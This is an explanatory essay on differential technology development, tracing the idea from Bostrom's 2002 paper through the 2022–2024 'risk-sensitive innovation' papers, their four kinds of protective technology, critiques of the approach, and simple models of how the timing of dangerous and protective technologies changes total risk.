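# Differential technology development and its lists of protective technologies

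## What differential technology development means and how it began

Differential technology development is a strategy for reducing the dangers of new technology by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect against a danger and slow down those that create it, so that the protection is in place first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). It has since spread from a small circle of researchers on catastrophic risk to discussions of science policy and artificial intelligence.

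Suppose, for example, that laboratories will eventually be able to build a virus more lethal than any natural one, and that vaccine makers will eventually be able to produce a new vaccine within weeks. If the fast vaccines come first, an outbreak of the new virus may stay small. If the virus comes first, people have no defence during the years it takes to finish developing the vaccine technology. Both technologies arrive in either case, but many more people may die if the virus comes first.

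Real cases tend to be less clear-cut. Around 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice as pests ended up with a modified mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice. As Bostrom noted, it also killed half of the vaccinated mice. The existing vaccine was very valuable, but far from enough to make the mice safe.

The mousepox work is also an example of dual use, where the same knowledge or equipment can be used to help or to harm. It began as pest control research, and the team published it in the open literature, where anyone who wanted to make smallpox deadlier could read it.

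Bostrom's main concern was existential risk, which he defined as a risk that, if realized, would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons falls outside this definition because humanity could eventually recover. People have mostly learned to manage dangerous technologies by trial and error, adding safeguards after accidents. That would be impossible after an existential catastrophe, which is a large part of the case for developing protections in advance.

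In artificial intelligence, a narrow system is one built for one kind of task and of little use far outside it, such as a program that only checks orders for synthetic DNA against known pathogens. General AI capability is the ability of one system to do many different kinds of task, and developers raise it by improving the underlying model. Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. General capability is broadly dual-use. A model that gets better at designing vaccines because it gets better at biology as a whole may also get better at designing pathogens. Anyone applying the strategy to AI therefore has to ask whether AI's protective uses can come before general capability or depend on it.

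### Earlier roots and the argument of 2002

The idea predates its name, and Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, identifies a possible first case in China's Warring States era. Followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also developed and taught defensive warfare techniques, hoping to make aggression impractical.

The modern version grew out of worries about nanotechnology, especially bacteria-sized machines that could copy themselves. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that such replicators could be too tough and fast-spreading to stop, "at least if we make no preparation" (quoted in Freitas 2000, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*). One preparation he had in mind was an "active shield", a sort of immune system for the planet. Another, described in the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and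 Abuse*, was a sealed microscopic laboratory in which a researcher could build anything but get only information out.

In a 2000 essay for *Wired*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, instead called for giving up some lines of research altogether. Bostrom cited both men and thanked Joy for discussions, but he opened his section on differential development with reasons why giving up lines of research will usually fail.

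Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop people from developing it in a world with many autonomous powers and fairly limited surveillance. The technologies that worried him most also need neither rare materials nor large factories, so inspectors would have little to look for, and someone would probably evade any ban.

How much harm comes from violating a ban depends on the technology. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be enough if most countries mostly obey it, since a little cheating does a little damage. But a single release of a nanobot that replicates in the natural environment could end humanity, so a ban on such nanobots fails even if ninety-nine laboratories out of a hundred obey it.

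Bostrom argued that people can influence the rate at which technologies develop and "potentially the sequence", though he noted that the extent of this influence depends on who "we" are. He therefore recommended slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up that of beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". His examples included vaccines, sensors, protective gear and, more surprisingly, superintelligence.

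Bostrom wrote about implementing technologies, so the aim is to deploy a protection before the danger spreads. For nanotechnology, he wanted defence systems in operation before many independent powers had offensive capabilities. A defence that exists only as a prototype therefore counts for little, and one careful government having a weapon is less worrying than many powers having it.

Bostrom also treated developments as neutral for security if they help attackers and defenders equally, unless they come from countries "we identify as responsible". He counted those countries' lead over potential enemies as a gain. Readers in other countries will see this differently, and Bostrom left the exception out of his later one-sentence statements of the principle.

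The premise about bans is the easiest to check against history. Sandberg reviewed many attempts to ban or control technologies and found that none was completely effective. Some still worked tolerably well, especially where the necessary equipment was large and visible or where few people wanted the technology. That agrees with Bostrom's conditions, and it suggests a more favorable view of imperfect bans than his opening might convey. A ban that fails after twenty years has still delayed the technology by twenty years, and that delay is what someone trying to change the order of arrival wants.

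Bostrom relied on this kind of temporary restriction. Just before the section on differential development, he imagined that a leading laboratory had built an assembler, a device that could build a wide range of objects with atomic precision, and that others would soon follow. Dangerous replicators would be much easier to make with it than a reliable defence. He proposed limiting the uses of assemblers everywhere until countermeasures were in place, and compelling unwilling states by force if persuasion failed. This is the same reordering by much harsher means. The strategy is hardest to apply when the dangerous technology is easier to build than the protective one, as Bostrom thought was the case with nanotechnology.

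Even a defence that arrives on time does not remove every danger. It might stop a terrorist's replicators but still leave rival states in an arms race with strong reasons to strike first. Bostrom observed that the nuclear arms race happened even though people had predicted it.

### The technology completion conjecture

In 2002 Bostrom claimed only that the profitable technologies will probably be developed. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he made a stronger claim, the technology completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. For this to be true, engineers would not have to build every possible machine, only find some way of doing each important thing.

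The argument is that withdrawing all funding from a line of research delays the resulting capability but does not prevent it. Science elsewhere continues, instruments improve and general understanding grows. Eventually, either somebody reaches the same capability by an indirect route, or the abandoned route becomes so easy that a tiny effort completes it.

Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve, however long people tried. Or people might never develop some technology within their power, even though research in general continued. Someone could also accept the conjecture but deny that its condition will be met, because they expect research to stop before the work is complete.

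Sandberg considers a more mathematical objection. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, but any civilisation has finite matter and time, so there must be some fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He sets this aside as uninteresting. To him, the practical issue is whether an advanced civilisation could get a significant capability if somebody in it wanted one.

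His evidence for the conjecture is a few old visions that came true. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters followed centuries later. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1923 about using genetic engineering to improve human health, and doctors now practise gene therapy. These cases lend the conjecture some support, but a list of successes cannot show that there were no failures, and nobody can check what will "eventually" happen. The conjecture seems safer as a planning assumption than as an established pattern.

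One of Sandberg's cases is the mechanical calculating machine that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, but the workshops of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts precisely enough, so the machine came more than a century and a half after it first became feasible. Even a technology that is certain to arrive may therefore arrive at very different times, and the strategy depends on this. If the conjecture holds, there is little point in arguing about whether a dangerous capability will ever exist, but there is still a great deal to decide about when it arrives and what is already in place by then.

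In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used this point to answer a common objection to funding cuts. When a policymaker proposes cutting funding for a field because of its long-run dangers, scientists often reply that the cut is futile because somebody else will do the work. Bostrom noted that hardly anyone says this about a proposed increase, although the same logic would apply. Self-interest is one explanation. He offered another, in which a technology brings a small benefit *B* to the country that develops it and a larger harm *H* to everybody. If *H* is coming regardless, even a largely altruistic government might as well collect *B*. But this calculation treats the date of *H* as fixed. A country that speeds up the technology may bring the harm forward to a time when the world has less protection against it, and would be responsible for the extra damage.

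Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after long sea voyages, and he argues that if they had come first, the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics. But he adds in a footnote that Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and that the practice may be centuries older. Inoculation therefore existed while smallpox was killing people in the Americas, but it didn't help them because it had not reached them. A protection can be invented long before it is deployed where it is needed, which is why Bostrom emphasized implementation in 2002.

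### How the idea changed up to 2020

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the idea beyond technology. They argued that a good outcome from superintelligence would also depend on first solving certain problems in decision theory and value theory, and those solutions would hardly count as technologies. They therefore proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it, and they treated Bostrom's version as a special case. For AI this meant that work on safety should outpace work on capability, so that safe superhuman AIs come before arbitrary ones.

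The change of subject also made the problem harder. A government can fund a vaccine without developing the virus. But a safe superhuman AI needs the same advances in capability as an unsafe one, plus advances in safety, so much of the work towards the safe version is also work towards the dangerous one.

Tomasik widened the idea again in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. Writing for a group concerned with preventing suffering, he said he would replace Muehlhauser and Salamon's "risk" with "suffering". He added the social sciences, a cosmopolitan outlook and institutions for cooperation to the things worth advancing. He tentatively concluded that speeding up technology as a whole is probably net negative, with plenty of exceptions.

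Tomasik's concern is how much wisdom a society has accumulated by the time it reaches a given level of technology. If people in the Middle Ages had raced to the verge of general AI, he thinks their institutions would have improved along the way, but much less than they actually did over the intervening centuries. He also considers reasons against slowing down. Present conditions may be unusually good, and delay might run into another cold war. Slower growth could itself cause wars that set off an AI arms race. And if those chasing fast breakthroughs keep their pace while everyone else stops to reflect, the people who reflect are less likely to win the race.

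A version this broad loses the clarity of an example like a vaccine, which guards against a specific danger and which people can check for effectiveness. It is much less clear what danger a liberal-arts education guards against, and Tomasik concedes that education speeds up technology as well as wisdom.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, later classified differential technological development as a part of differential intellectual progress, which is itself a part of "differential progress", a category broad enough to include the spread of democracy. The group also distinguished all three from doing good in general. Handing out bednets against malaria may do a lot of good without having much effect on catastrophic risk. Delaying a technology with enormous benefits and a minute risk would count as differential progress but could still be a mistake.

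In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still limited his recommendation to technology. He restated it as a principle of retarding dangerous and harmful technologies, "especially ones that raise the level of existential risk", and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the existential risks from nature or from other technologies. The definition now included existential risk, the theme of the 2002 paper, and added nature to technology as a source of danger. It also replaced "implementation" with "development", which removed the explicit reminder that a protection has to be in use. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's reconstruction of the book's arguments, presents the principle alongside two policies that a government might consider, slowing the development of machine superintelligence and slowing the development of cognitive enhancement. Many readers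 met the idea in *Superintelligence*, and Sandberg, for one, credits the book with the first formulation, although Bostrom had published one in 2002.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) kept the 2014 wording of the principle but extended it to cover "devastational" harms as well. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He admits that differential development makes little sense if the colour of every ball is a complete surprise. To allow for clues beforehand, he suggests imagining that the balls differ in texture and that texture is correlated with colour. He also imagines elastic bands between some of the balls,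 because developing one technology tends to lead to others.

When the protective technology cannot come first, the 2019 paper recommends keeping the gap short, so that other countermeasures, or luck, may prevent disaster in the meantime. Bostrom rejected stopping technological development in general as unrealistic and, if anyone managed it, a catastrophe in its own right. But he was happy to recommend abstaining from particular projects, such as laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. Slightly cheaper nuclear energy, he argued, would be poor compensation for that risk.

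By 2019 Bostrom was more modest about what reordering can do. Where protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or where attackers keep the advantage even after both sides' technology has matured, a better order buys time but doesn't solve the problem. He asks the reader to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. There may be no equivalent of a vaccine against that. He had written in 2002 that "our focus should be" on differential development, but he now treated it as a partial measure and looked to far more intensive policing and stronger global governance for general protection. He left their drawbacks almost entirely aside.

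Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, briefly discussed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. Ord wrote that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but people could still lower existential risk by making protective technologies advance faster than dangerous ones. He mentions only one of Bostrom's two levers, acceleration, which Convergence Analysis also tentatively favoured. One practical reason to prefer acceleration is that people generally like new technology and research funding, so they resist restrictions on them more than useful additions. Accelerating protective work is easiest when it is separate from the dangerous work, as with vaccines, and hardest when the two share most of their research.

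Until then, the idea had been discussed mostly by people who already worried about existential risk. In 2022, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues wrote in *Differential technology development* that the literature on the concept was fairly extensive but confined to "a limited community". They aimed to restate it in terms of responsible innovation, the field that studies how funders and researchers can take the social effects of their work into account.

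## The 2022 responsible-innovation version and its four kinds of technology

Supporters of responsible innovation want scientists, companies and funders to anticipate a new technology's effects on society and to steer its development, preferably together with the people it will affect. *Responsible Innovation (RI) in the midst of an innovation crisis* (von Schomberg and Blok, 2020) describes the field's guiding idea as steering science and technology towards outcomes society considers desirable, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The European Union made responsible innovation a theme of its main research programme in 2014, so by 2022 many people who fund or manage research had at least come across the term.

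In practice this often means looking closely at one project. One safety-focused branch of the field, described in *Safe-by-Design in Engineering*, encourages engineers to anticipate a product's risks while designing it, so that they can prevent harm rather than deal with its consequences. A company developing a pesticide, for example, would look for ways to make that pesticide less toxic.

Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg wrote in their October 2022 preprint that responsible innovation had "largely focused on shaping individual technologies", although some technologies reduce the risks of others or can replace them. For example, someone reviewing plans for a coal plant can ask for better filters, but the largest improvement might come from spending the money on solar panels instead, and a review of the coal plant alone is unlikely to lead to that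 choice. Sandbrink and his colleagues therefore wanted governments and funders to consider a whole portfolio of technologies and how they interact.

The 2022 paper takes climate policy as its model. Governments have supported low-emission technologies because these can displace fossil fuels, and the paper proposes a similar approach to other dangers, especially those from synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Climate policy is a much more familiar starting point than Bostrom's self-replicating nanobots, and it shows that governments can sometimes carry out such a policy. It is also a fairly easy case, because fossil fuels do their damage gradually and people can measure emissions and buy the alternatives, all of which may not be true of an engineered pandemic.

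### The four kinds

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues defined four kinds of technology in their announcement of the preprint. One kind, risk-increasing technology, harms society either insidiously or through its potential to cause a catastrophe. Coal power does gradual harm, while a method for making viruses more transmissible might do none for years and then contribute to a pandemic. Bostrom had mostly been concerned with catastrophic harm, but this definition gives gradual harm equal weight.

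The other three kinds are protective, and they lower risk in different ways.

A safety technology reduces harm by modifying the risky technology itself. One example from Sandberg's own chapter on the subject is carbon capture. The power station keeps burning coal, but added equipment catches carbon dioxide before it reaches the atmosphere. Another of his examples is the permissive action link, a coded lock that makes a nuclear weapon harder to set off by accident or without permission but doesn't reduce its destructive power.

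A safety technology works only if the people in charge of the risky technology use it properly. Resentment in the military delayed the locks for many years after they became mandatory, and Sandberg notes that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. He also says that safety features often have little effect when engineers add them late, so the order of development can matter even within a single project.

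A defensive technology reduces the danger without modifying its source. A vaccine makes people harder to infect or less likely to become seriously ill, but it doesn't change the virus in circulation or the laboratory methods that produced it. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers protects secrets while leaving the computers as powerful as ever. The people in danger can often adopt a defensive technology without the cooperation of whoever controls the risky one, which is a great advantage if that person is hostile or careless.

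The defence does have to be ready in time, though. In *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, a 2022 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, the biologist Kevin Esvelt pointed out that the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected over a quarter of Americans within 100 days of scientists sequencing it. He concluded that nobody would have time to develop, manufacture and distribute a medical countermeasure to the next such virus. Sandbrink favoured measures that help against a pandemic of any origin, such as better protective equipment and early pathogen detection.

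A substitute technology provides benefits similar to those of a risky technology, but with less risk. The paper's main example is clean energy, and another example is replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals. A substitute lowers risk only to the extent that people switch to it. If a country builds solar panels and still burns as much coal as it would have without them, it gets more electricity but does not reduce its emissions.

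A substitute is not necessarily safe either. *The low‐carbon risk society*, a 2024 study of energy policy, sets out twelve trade-offs between risks for each of three low-carbon innovations: solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-efficiency retrofits. Some of these trade-offs shift a risk from one group to another. Sandberg thinks solar power is fairly obviously a far better choice than coal, and that may still be true. But showing that a technology is a substitute, as the 2022 paper defines the term, requires comparing everything that both technologies do, including whom they harm.

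### Seat belts and other borderline cases

The boundaries between these categories are uncertain. Sandberg classifies car seat belts as defensive, along with airbags, safety glass and crumple zones, on the grounds that they add features without changing the car's basic technology. But manufacturers fit seat belts to the car, so they also seem to modify a risky technology, which would make them a safety technology.

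This depends on what counts as "the car". If the risky technology is a heavy vehicle travelling at speed, a seat belt protects the person inside without changing it. If the risky technology is the product that people buy, a seat belt modifies it as much as carbon capture equipment modifies a power station, and Sandberg classes carbon capture as a safety technology. Crumple zones are even harder to classify, since engineers have to redesign the body of the car to create them.

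One way to make his examples consistent is to ask whether a technology reduces a hazard at its source or only the injury the hazard causes. Carbon capture reduces emissions from the chimney. A seat belt makes the driver more likely to survive a crash but doesn't prevent it. By this test, automatic brakes would be a safety technology and airbags a defensive one. However, the paper's definitions don't use this test and refer only to modification.

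The label is more useful for identifying who has to cooperate than for many other purposes, where it hardly matters. A government can require seat belts, for example, without deciding what kind of technology they are. But seat belts work only if the manufacturer installs them and the driver wears them. This need for cooperation is a weakness they share with the locks on nuclear weapons, and it makes them less independent than a vaccine.

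Substitutes have unclear boundaries too. Participants in *Beyond defensive technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised landmines that deactivate themselves after a time as a possible substitute for ordinary ones. These mines serve the same military purpose and are less dangerous to civilians years later, but one could equally call them ordinary mines with a safety feature.

A technology's kind also depends on which danger one has in mind. Vaccines are usually defensive, but researchers have proposed vaccines that would spread by themselves through wild animals on a modified virus. Sandberg regards these as a clear biosecurity risk and suggests delivery without viruses as a substitute, so a vaccine can be either the risky technology or the protection against it.

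Sandbrink described a related problem on the podcast. Scientists working on gene therapy, cancer treatments and vaccines engineer viruses to deliver their products, and some of their methods could also be used on pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The research behind a vaccine may increase risk even if the vaccine itself is defensive. Anyone listing protective technologies therefore has to say what each one protects against, and preferably what else its development makes possible.

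### Two conditions

The authors wrote that their approach is useful in practice only if people can anticipate or identify a technology's effects and can change when it arrives relative to other technologies. In each version of the paper, they concluded that both are sometimes possible.

Both conditions must hold in the same case. A funder who foresees a danger but can't affect the timing of anything relevant has to prepare another way. If a funder can speed up research but misjudges its effects, the funding may make the danger arrive sooner.

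The conditions are a little easier to meet than they may first appear, because "identifying" an effect doesn't require predicting it before the technology exists. According to the 2022 abstract, the approach may still be useful even late in the diffusion of a harmful technology. That is plausible for fossil fuels, which have been used for a very long time but whose remaining emissions are still worth avoiding. It is much less plausible for a technology whose first serious misuse could be a catastrophe.

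Changing when one technology arrives relative to another doesn't require control over both. Somebody who cannot slow the spread of virus engineering may still be able to fund better detection of new viruses. The 2023 version says that delaying a technology or making it safer may be difficult unless one actor, or a few who coordinate, lead its development. This passage is reproduced in *Thinking Out Loud*, a reader's notes on that version.

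### From a principle to risk-sensitive innovation

The authors changed the name of the idea and their claims about it over the next two years. They revised the preprint in December 2023, and *Science and Public Policy* published the final article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), in July 2024.

| Version | What the authors call the idea | What it involves | What to do with risky technologies |
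|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Differential technology development, a "responsible innovation principle" | Using risk-reducing interactions between technologies by changing their relative timing | Delay |
| December 2023 | Differential technology development, an "innovation governance consideration" | Considering opportunities to change relative timing so as to reduce a specific risk | Delay or halt |
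| July 2024 | Risk-sensitive innovation | Using interactions between technologies to reduce specific risks | Delay or halt |

They mainly softened how much the idea demands of people. In 2022 they proposed a principle that "calls for" funders and governments to act in a certain way. By the end of 2023 it was something to consider, and Sandberg and his co-authors described it as "not a substitute for broader responsible innovation governance, but rather one lens". They meant that the lens may help people think of policy options, which they would then assess more broadly.

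The revised abstract also omits the criticism of responsible innovation that opened the 2022 version and begins instead with the success of low-emission technologies. It no longer includes the claim about late diffusion or calls the potential risks from synthetic biology and AI "catastrophic".

The sentence about the lens is also gone from the 2024 abstract. Timing is no longer part of the definition, but the ability to change it is still one of the two conditions, so the method is much the same. The old name described a particular thing to do, but the new one describes a general attitude to innovation, so a reader who saw only the new name would have little reason to guess that it involves putting technologies in a certain order.

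In 2022 the authors suggested that it may be beneficial to delay risk-increasing technologies, and in both later versions they wrote "delay or halt". Halting is a stronger measure, and it is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, under which stopping one line of research only delays the result. A lasting halt is easiest to imagine when a good substitute already exists. For example, few people have a reason to keep making ozone-depleting refrigerants if other refrigerants work just as well.

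Sandbrink and colleagues explained in 2022 that they kept the older name because they considered it the best fit for bringing the article into the responsible-innovation literature. Their leading alternatives were "responsible innovation sequencing" and "differential progress". The 2024 abstract introduces "risk-sensitive innovation" without explaining the change. Both "differential technological development" and "responsible innovation" are still among the article's keywords.

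### Who decides what counts as a risk

Sorting technologies into kinds requires some agreement about what a risk is. *The Ethical and Responsible Development and Application of Advanced Brain Machine Interfaces*, a paper on devices that connect brains to computers, treats risk as a threat to something people value, such as their dignity, privacy or autonomy, as well as their health or money. It says innovators should ask "risk to whom or what?". The answer can determine how one classifies a technology. In 2002, for instance, Bostrom included surveillance among the technologies that could reduce a wide range of risks. But in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and notes that many people see it as a tool of tyranny.

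A technology can also protect some people at the expense of others. *Thinking Out Loud* gives the examples of SUVs, which shift danger onto smaller cars, and flood barriers that increase erosion on neighbouring land. The buyer of an SUV could honestly call it a protective technology, though the driver of a smaller car might disagree.

Even when people agree that a technology is needed, they may still have to choose how to develop it. Mintz-Woo (2024), in *A Directional Dilemma in Climate Innovation*, finds that different moral values give reasons to push the development of technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air in different directions.

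Deciding to delay a technology raises the same difficulty. The precautionary principle is the idea that regulators may restrict something before anyone has proved it harmful. *Precaution, Responsible Innovation and Beyond*, an article on agricultural biotechnology, recounts critics' complaint that people who use the principle notice the risks of new technology but overlook the risks of regulation. If a government slowed down work on engineered viruses, it might prevent an accident but also delay a gene therapy, so a list that names only the accident is biased toward delay.

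The authors come closest to a reply in 2023, when they describe the idea as one lens among several. Nobody then has to treat the lens as decisive, and a wider discussion can consider fairness, privacy and lost benefits before anyone adopts a policy. This seems right but incomplete, because somebody must choose the "specific risk" before using the lens, and that choice affects which options reach the wider discussion. The reply would be stronger if the people affected helped to choose the risk as well as judge the options, as responsible innovation would ordinarily recommend.

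One of two further replies in Sandberg's chapter is that people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad but disagree less about what makes things safer. Nielsen accepts something like this for flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering. But he also discusses the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Its supporters thought it would improve safety, while many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely, because a country that felt protected might be more willing to strike first. Sandberg's claim seems to hold best for simple protections against accidents, and less well when an opponent will react.

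Nielsen's other reply is that a protective project doesn't need universal support. If some funders wrongly reject it, others can still pay for it, so good projects are more likely to be funded when many different people evaluate them. But the same freedom lets a single overconfident funder back a project that is protective only in name. Nielsen advises continually re-evaluating whether a line of work really reduces risk, and getting independent evaluations from diverse sources. That would help with both kinds of mistake, though it leaves open whose evaluation should prevail.

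### Whether more technology is the cure

Nielsen also objects to an assumption he sees behind the idea, that "the cure for technology is more technology". He argues that even apparently neutral developments shift power towards technocrats, and that supporters of differential development resemble supporters of almost unrestricted progress in this respect. A town that relies on an elaborate system to detect new pathogens, for example, also relies on the people who understand and run it.

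Braun (2024) criticizes responsible innovation more broadly, arguing that its practitioners fail to challenge the habit of using science to persuade the public that the present lacks something a new technology should supply. If Braun is right, a responsible-innovation review won't necessarily correct the assumption behind a list of protective technologies, since the reviewers may share it.

The objection applies mainly to the half of the strategy that speeds up technologies, because delaying or halting a dangerous technology is not a technological cure. In their 2022 announcement, the authors saw merit in defining technology broadly enough to include methods, techniques and ways of designing institutions, or in extending the idea beyond technology. Under the broader definition, a better inspection agency could count as a protective technology, but the four kinds would then cover almost any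 useful policy and be less informative.

Sandberg concedes that technological fixes "often have a bad name", and he lists conditions under which they tend to work, taken from the science-policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson. The fix should act directly on the cause of the problem. People should be able to judge its results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Research should improve an existing standard technical core, because entirely new tools may take too long or never arrive.

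A new vaccine made with an established method can satisfy all of these conditions. It acts on the infection, a trial can show whether fewer people fall ill, and manufacturers already know roughly how to produce it. Human enhancement technologies meet the second condition poorly because people disagree about what would count as success.

Sandberg is also less hopeful about general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and usually both good and bad. This complicates the authors' hope of applying the approach to AI. A program that screens orders for synthetic DNA fits fairly well among the protective kinds, because people can test whether it catches dangerous sequences. General AI capability doesn't clearly belong to any one of the four kinds, because it is broadly dual-use.

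## How the order of arrival changes total risk

When a protective technology arrives after the danger it guards against, people are unprotected in the meantime, and a longer gap makes a catastrophe more likely. If the danger has a constant yearly hazard *h* until the protection arrives *g* years later, the chance of a catastrophe during the gap is 1 − exp(−*hg*).

With an illustrative hazard of 2% a year, a ten-year gap between a dangerous technology and the one that protects against it gives about an 18% chance of catastrophe. Cutting the gap to five years lowers the chance to about 9.5%, even if the two technologies themselves are unchanged.

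In this model, delaying the danger by five years has the same effect as bringing the protection forward by five. Bringing both forward by five years leaves the gap between them unchanged, but speeding up all research in proportion shortens it. If the danger is due in ten years and the protection in twenty, doubling the speed of research brings them to five and ten years, and the gap falls from ten years to five.

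Few protections work perfectly, and the remaining hazard may last much longer than the gap. Suppose the protection removes 80% of the 2% hazard. The chance of a catastrophe over fifty years is then about 30% with a ten-year gap and 24% with a five-year gap. A more effective protection that removes 90% of the hazard but arrives after ten years also gives 24%. It would leave less total risk than the earlier protection over a longer period, but more over a shorter one.

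Crude measures can also help. If masks and quarantine halve the hazard for the ten years before a vaccine is ready, they lower the risk over those years to 9.5%, the same reduction as getting the vaccine five years sooner.

### Speeding up science as a whole

Speeding up science in general may make both dangerous and protective technologies arrive sooner. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) imagines a philanthropist whose grants make scientific institutions more effective. People become healthier and richer, but terrorists may also learn to engineer viruses sooner, perhaps before AI has helped anyone develop defences.

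Clancy calls the period in which small groups could make such viruses the "time of perils". In his main model, pausing science for a year delays this period by a year but also loses a year's progress in income and health. He illustrates the choice with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. If *d* is the extra yearly chance of death during the time of perils, one more year of it means an expected loss of 2*d* lifetimes, because if the child dies the grandchild is never born. A year of science improves the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by about 0.125% through income and 0.261% through health. The gain and loss are equal when *d* is about 0.2% a year, and in Clancy's fuller models the break-even point is between 0.13% and 0.15%.

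He compared this with forecasts from a tournament of 170 people. Half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and half were experts in the relevant subjects. The superforecasters' answers implied an extra risk of death of about 0.002% a year, and the experts' answers implied about 0.04%. Both are well below the break-even point, so faster science does more good than harm if extinction is not a possibility.

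Once Clancy included extinction, the result depended on whose forecasts he used. The experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk of about 0.023%, more than 140 times the superforecasters' figure. Pausing science is better if the long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing under the experts' forecasts, or more than roughly 20,000 to 100,000 such years under the superforecasters'. If the future is worth 1,000 such years, for example, a pause is better only under the experts' forecasts.

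Clancy trusts the superforecasters more and estimates about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He admits that even a small chance of so large a loss could outweigh the benefits, but he is reluctant to rely on his model so far from historical experience.

He also considers that a pause may come too late. If scientists have already published everything a bioterrorist needs, and AI will eventually make it usable, then stopping basic science delays the benefits, which may include protection against such an attack, without delaying the danger.

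Faster science might also end the time of perils sooner. Clancy argues that researchers respond to new threats, citing a finding that about 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 were related to COVID-19. The experts in the tournament also expected the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing over 1% of humanity to fall from about 0.4% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13% later in the century. But the COVID-19 research followed the outbreak, and such a response would be of little use after a catastrophe that nobody survives.

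Better science in general may not lower risk enough to make up for bringing danger forward. Clancy calculated that if a programme starts the time of perils a year earlier, it must lower the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to keep the total risk from rising. By his estimate, a typical year of science lowers ordinary mortality risk by only 0.26%. This seems to mean that anyone worried about extinction should fund protection specifically, and Clancy recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

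Clancy acknowledges that the two may be hard to separate. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that efforts to keep military science apart from open science work for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society.

### State risks and step risks

Some dangers persist throughout the time of perils, which lasts for years, while others come with a single event. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called these state risks and step risks. State risks accumulate for as long as people remain vulnerable, and McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives asteroid strikes and nuclear war as examples. Creating the first superintelligence is a step risk. The danger rises sharply around the time of its creation, and taking longer to get there doesn't in itself add to the danger.

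Delay gives people longer to make the step safer, but it also exposes them to more state risk while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares this to a heart patient deciding when to have a risky operation. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient could die first.

The same technology can pose either a one-time risk during a transition or a continuing risk. McAleese notes that AI would pose a continuing risk if computers became so powerful that anyone could build a superintelligence at home.

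### When waiting makes advanced AI safer

Let *s*(*t*) be the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives *t* years from now, and suppose this chance falls as safety work proceeds. Suppose also that a successful arrival ends a background hazard *h* from everything else. People then have to survive both the wait and the transition, and their chance of doing so is

exp(−*ht*) × (1 − *s*(*t*)).

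Waiting a little longer lowers total risk as long as −*s*′(*t*)/(1 − *s*(*t*)) is greater than *h*, where *s*′(*t*) is the rate of change of the step risk. The left side is the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe transition, and *h* is the yearly risk from waiting.

Suppose *s*(*t*) = 0.2·exp(−0.05*t*), so the step risk starts at 20% and falls by about 5% of its current value each year. The table shows the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition for three example background hazards.

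| Years of waiting | *h* = 2% a year | *h* = 0.2% a year | *h* = 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 71.9% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| 20 | 62.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| 33 | 49.7% | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| 46 | 39.1% | 89.4% | 93.6% |

With a hazard of 0.2% a year, the best wait is about 33 years. If protective technologies halve the hazard, the best wait rises to about 46 years. With a hazard of 2% a year, even the first year of waiting adds more risk than it removes, because safety work in that year improves the chance of a safe transition by only about 1.25%.

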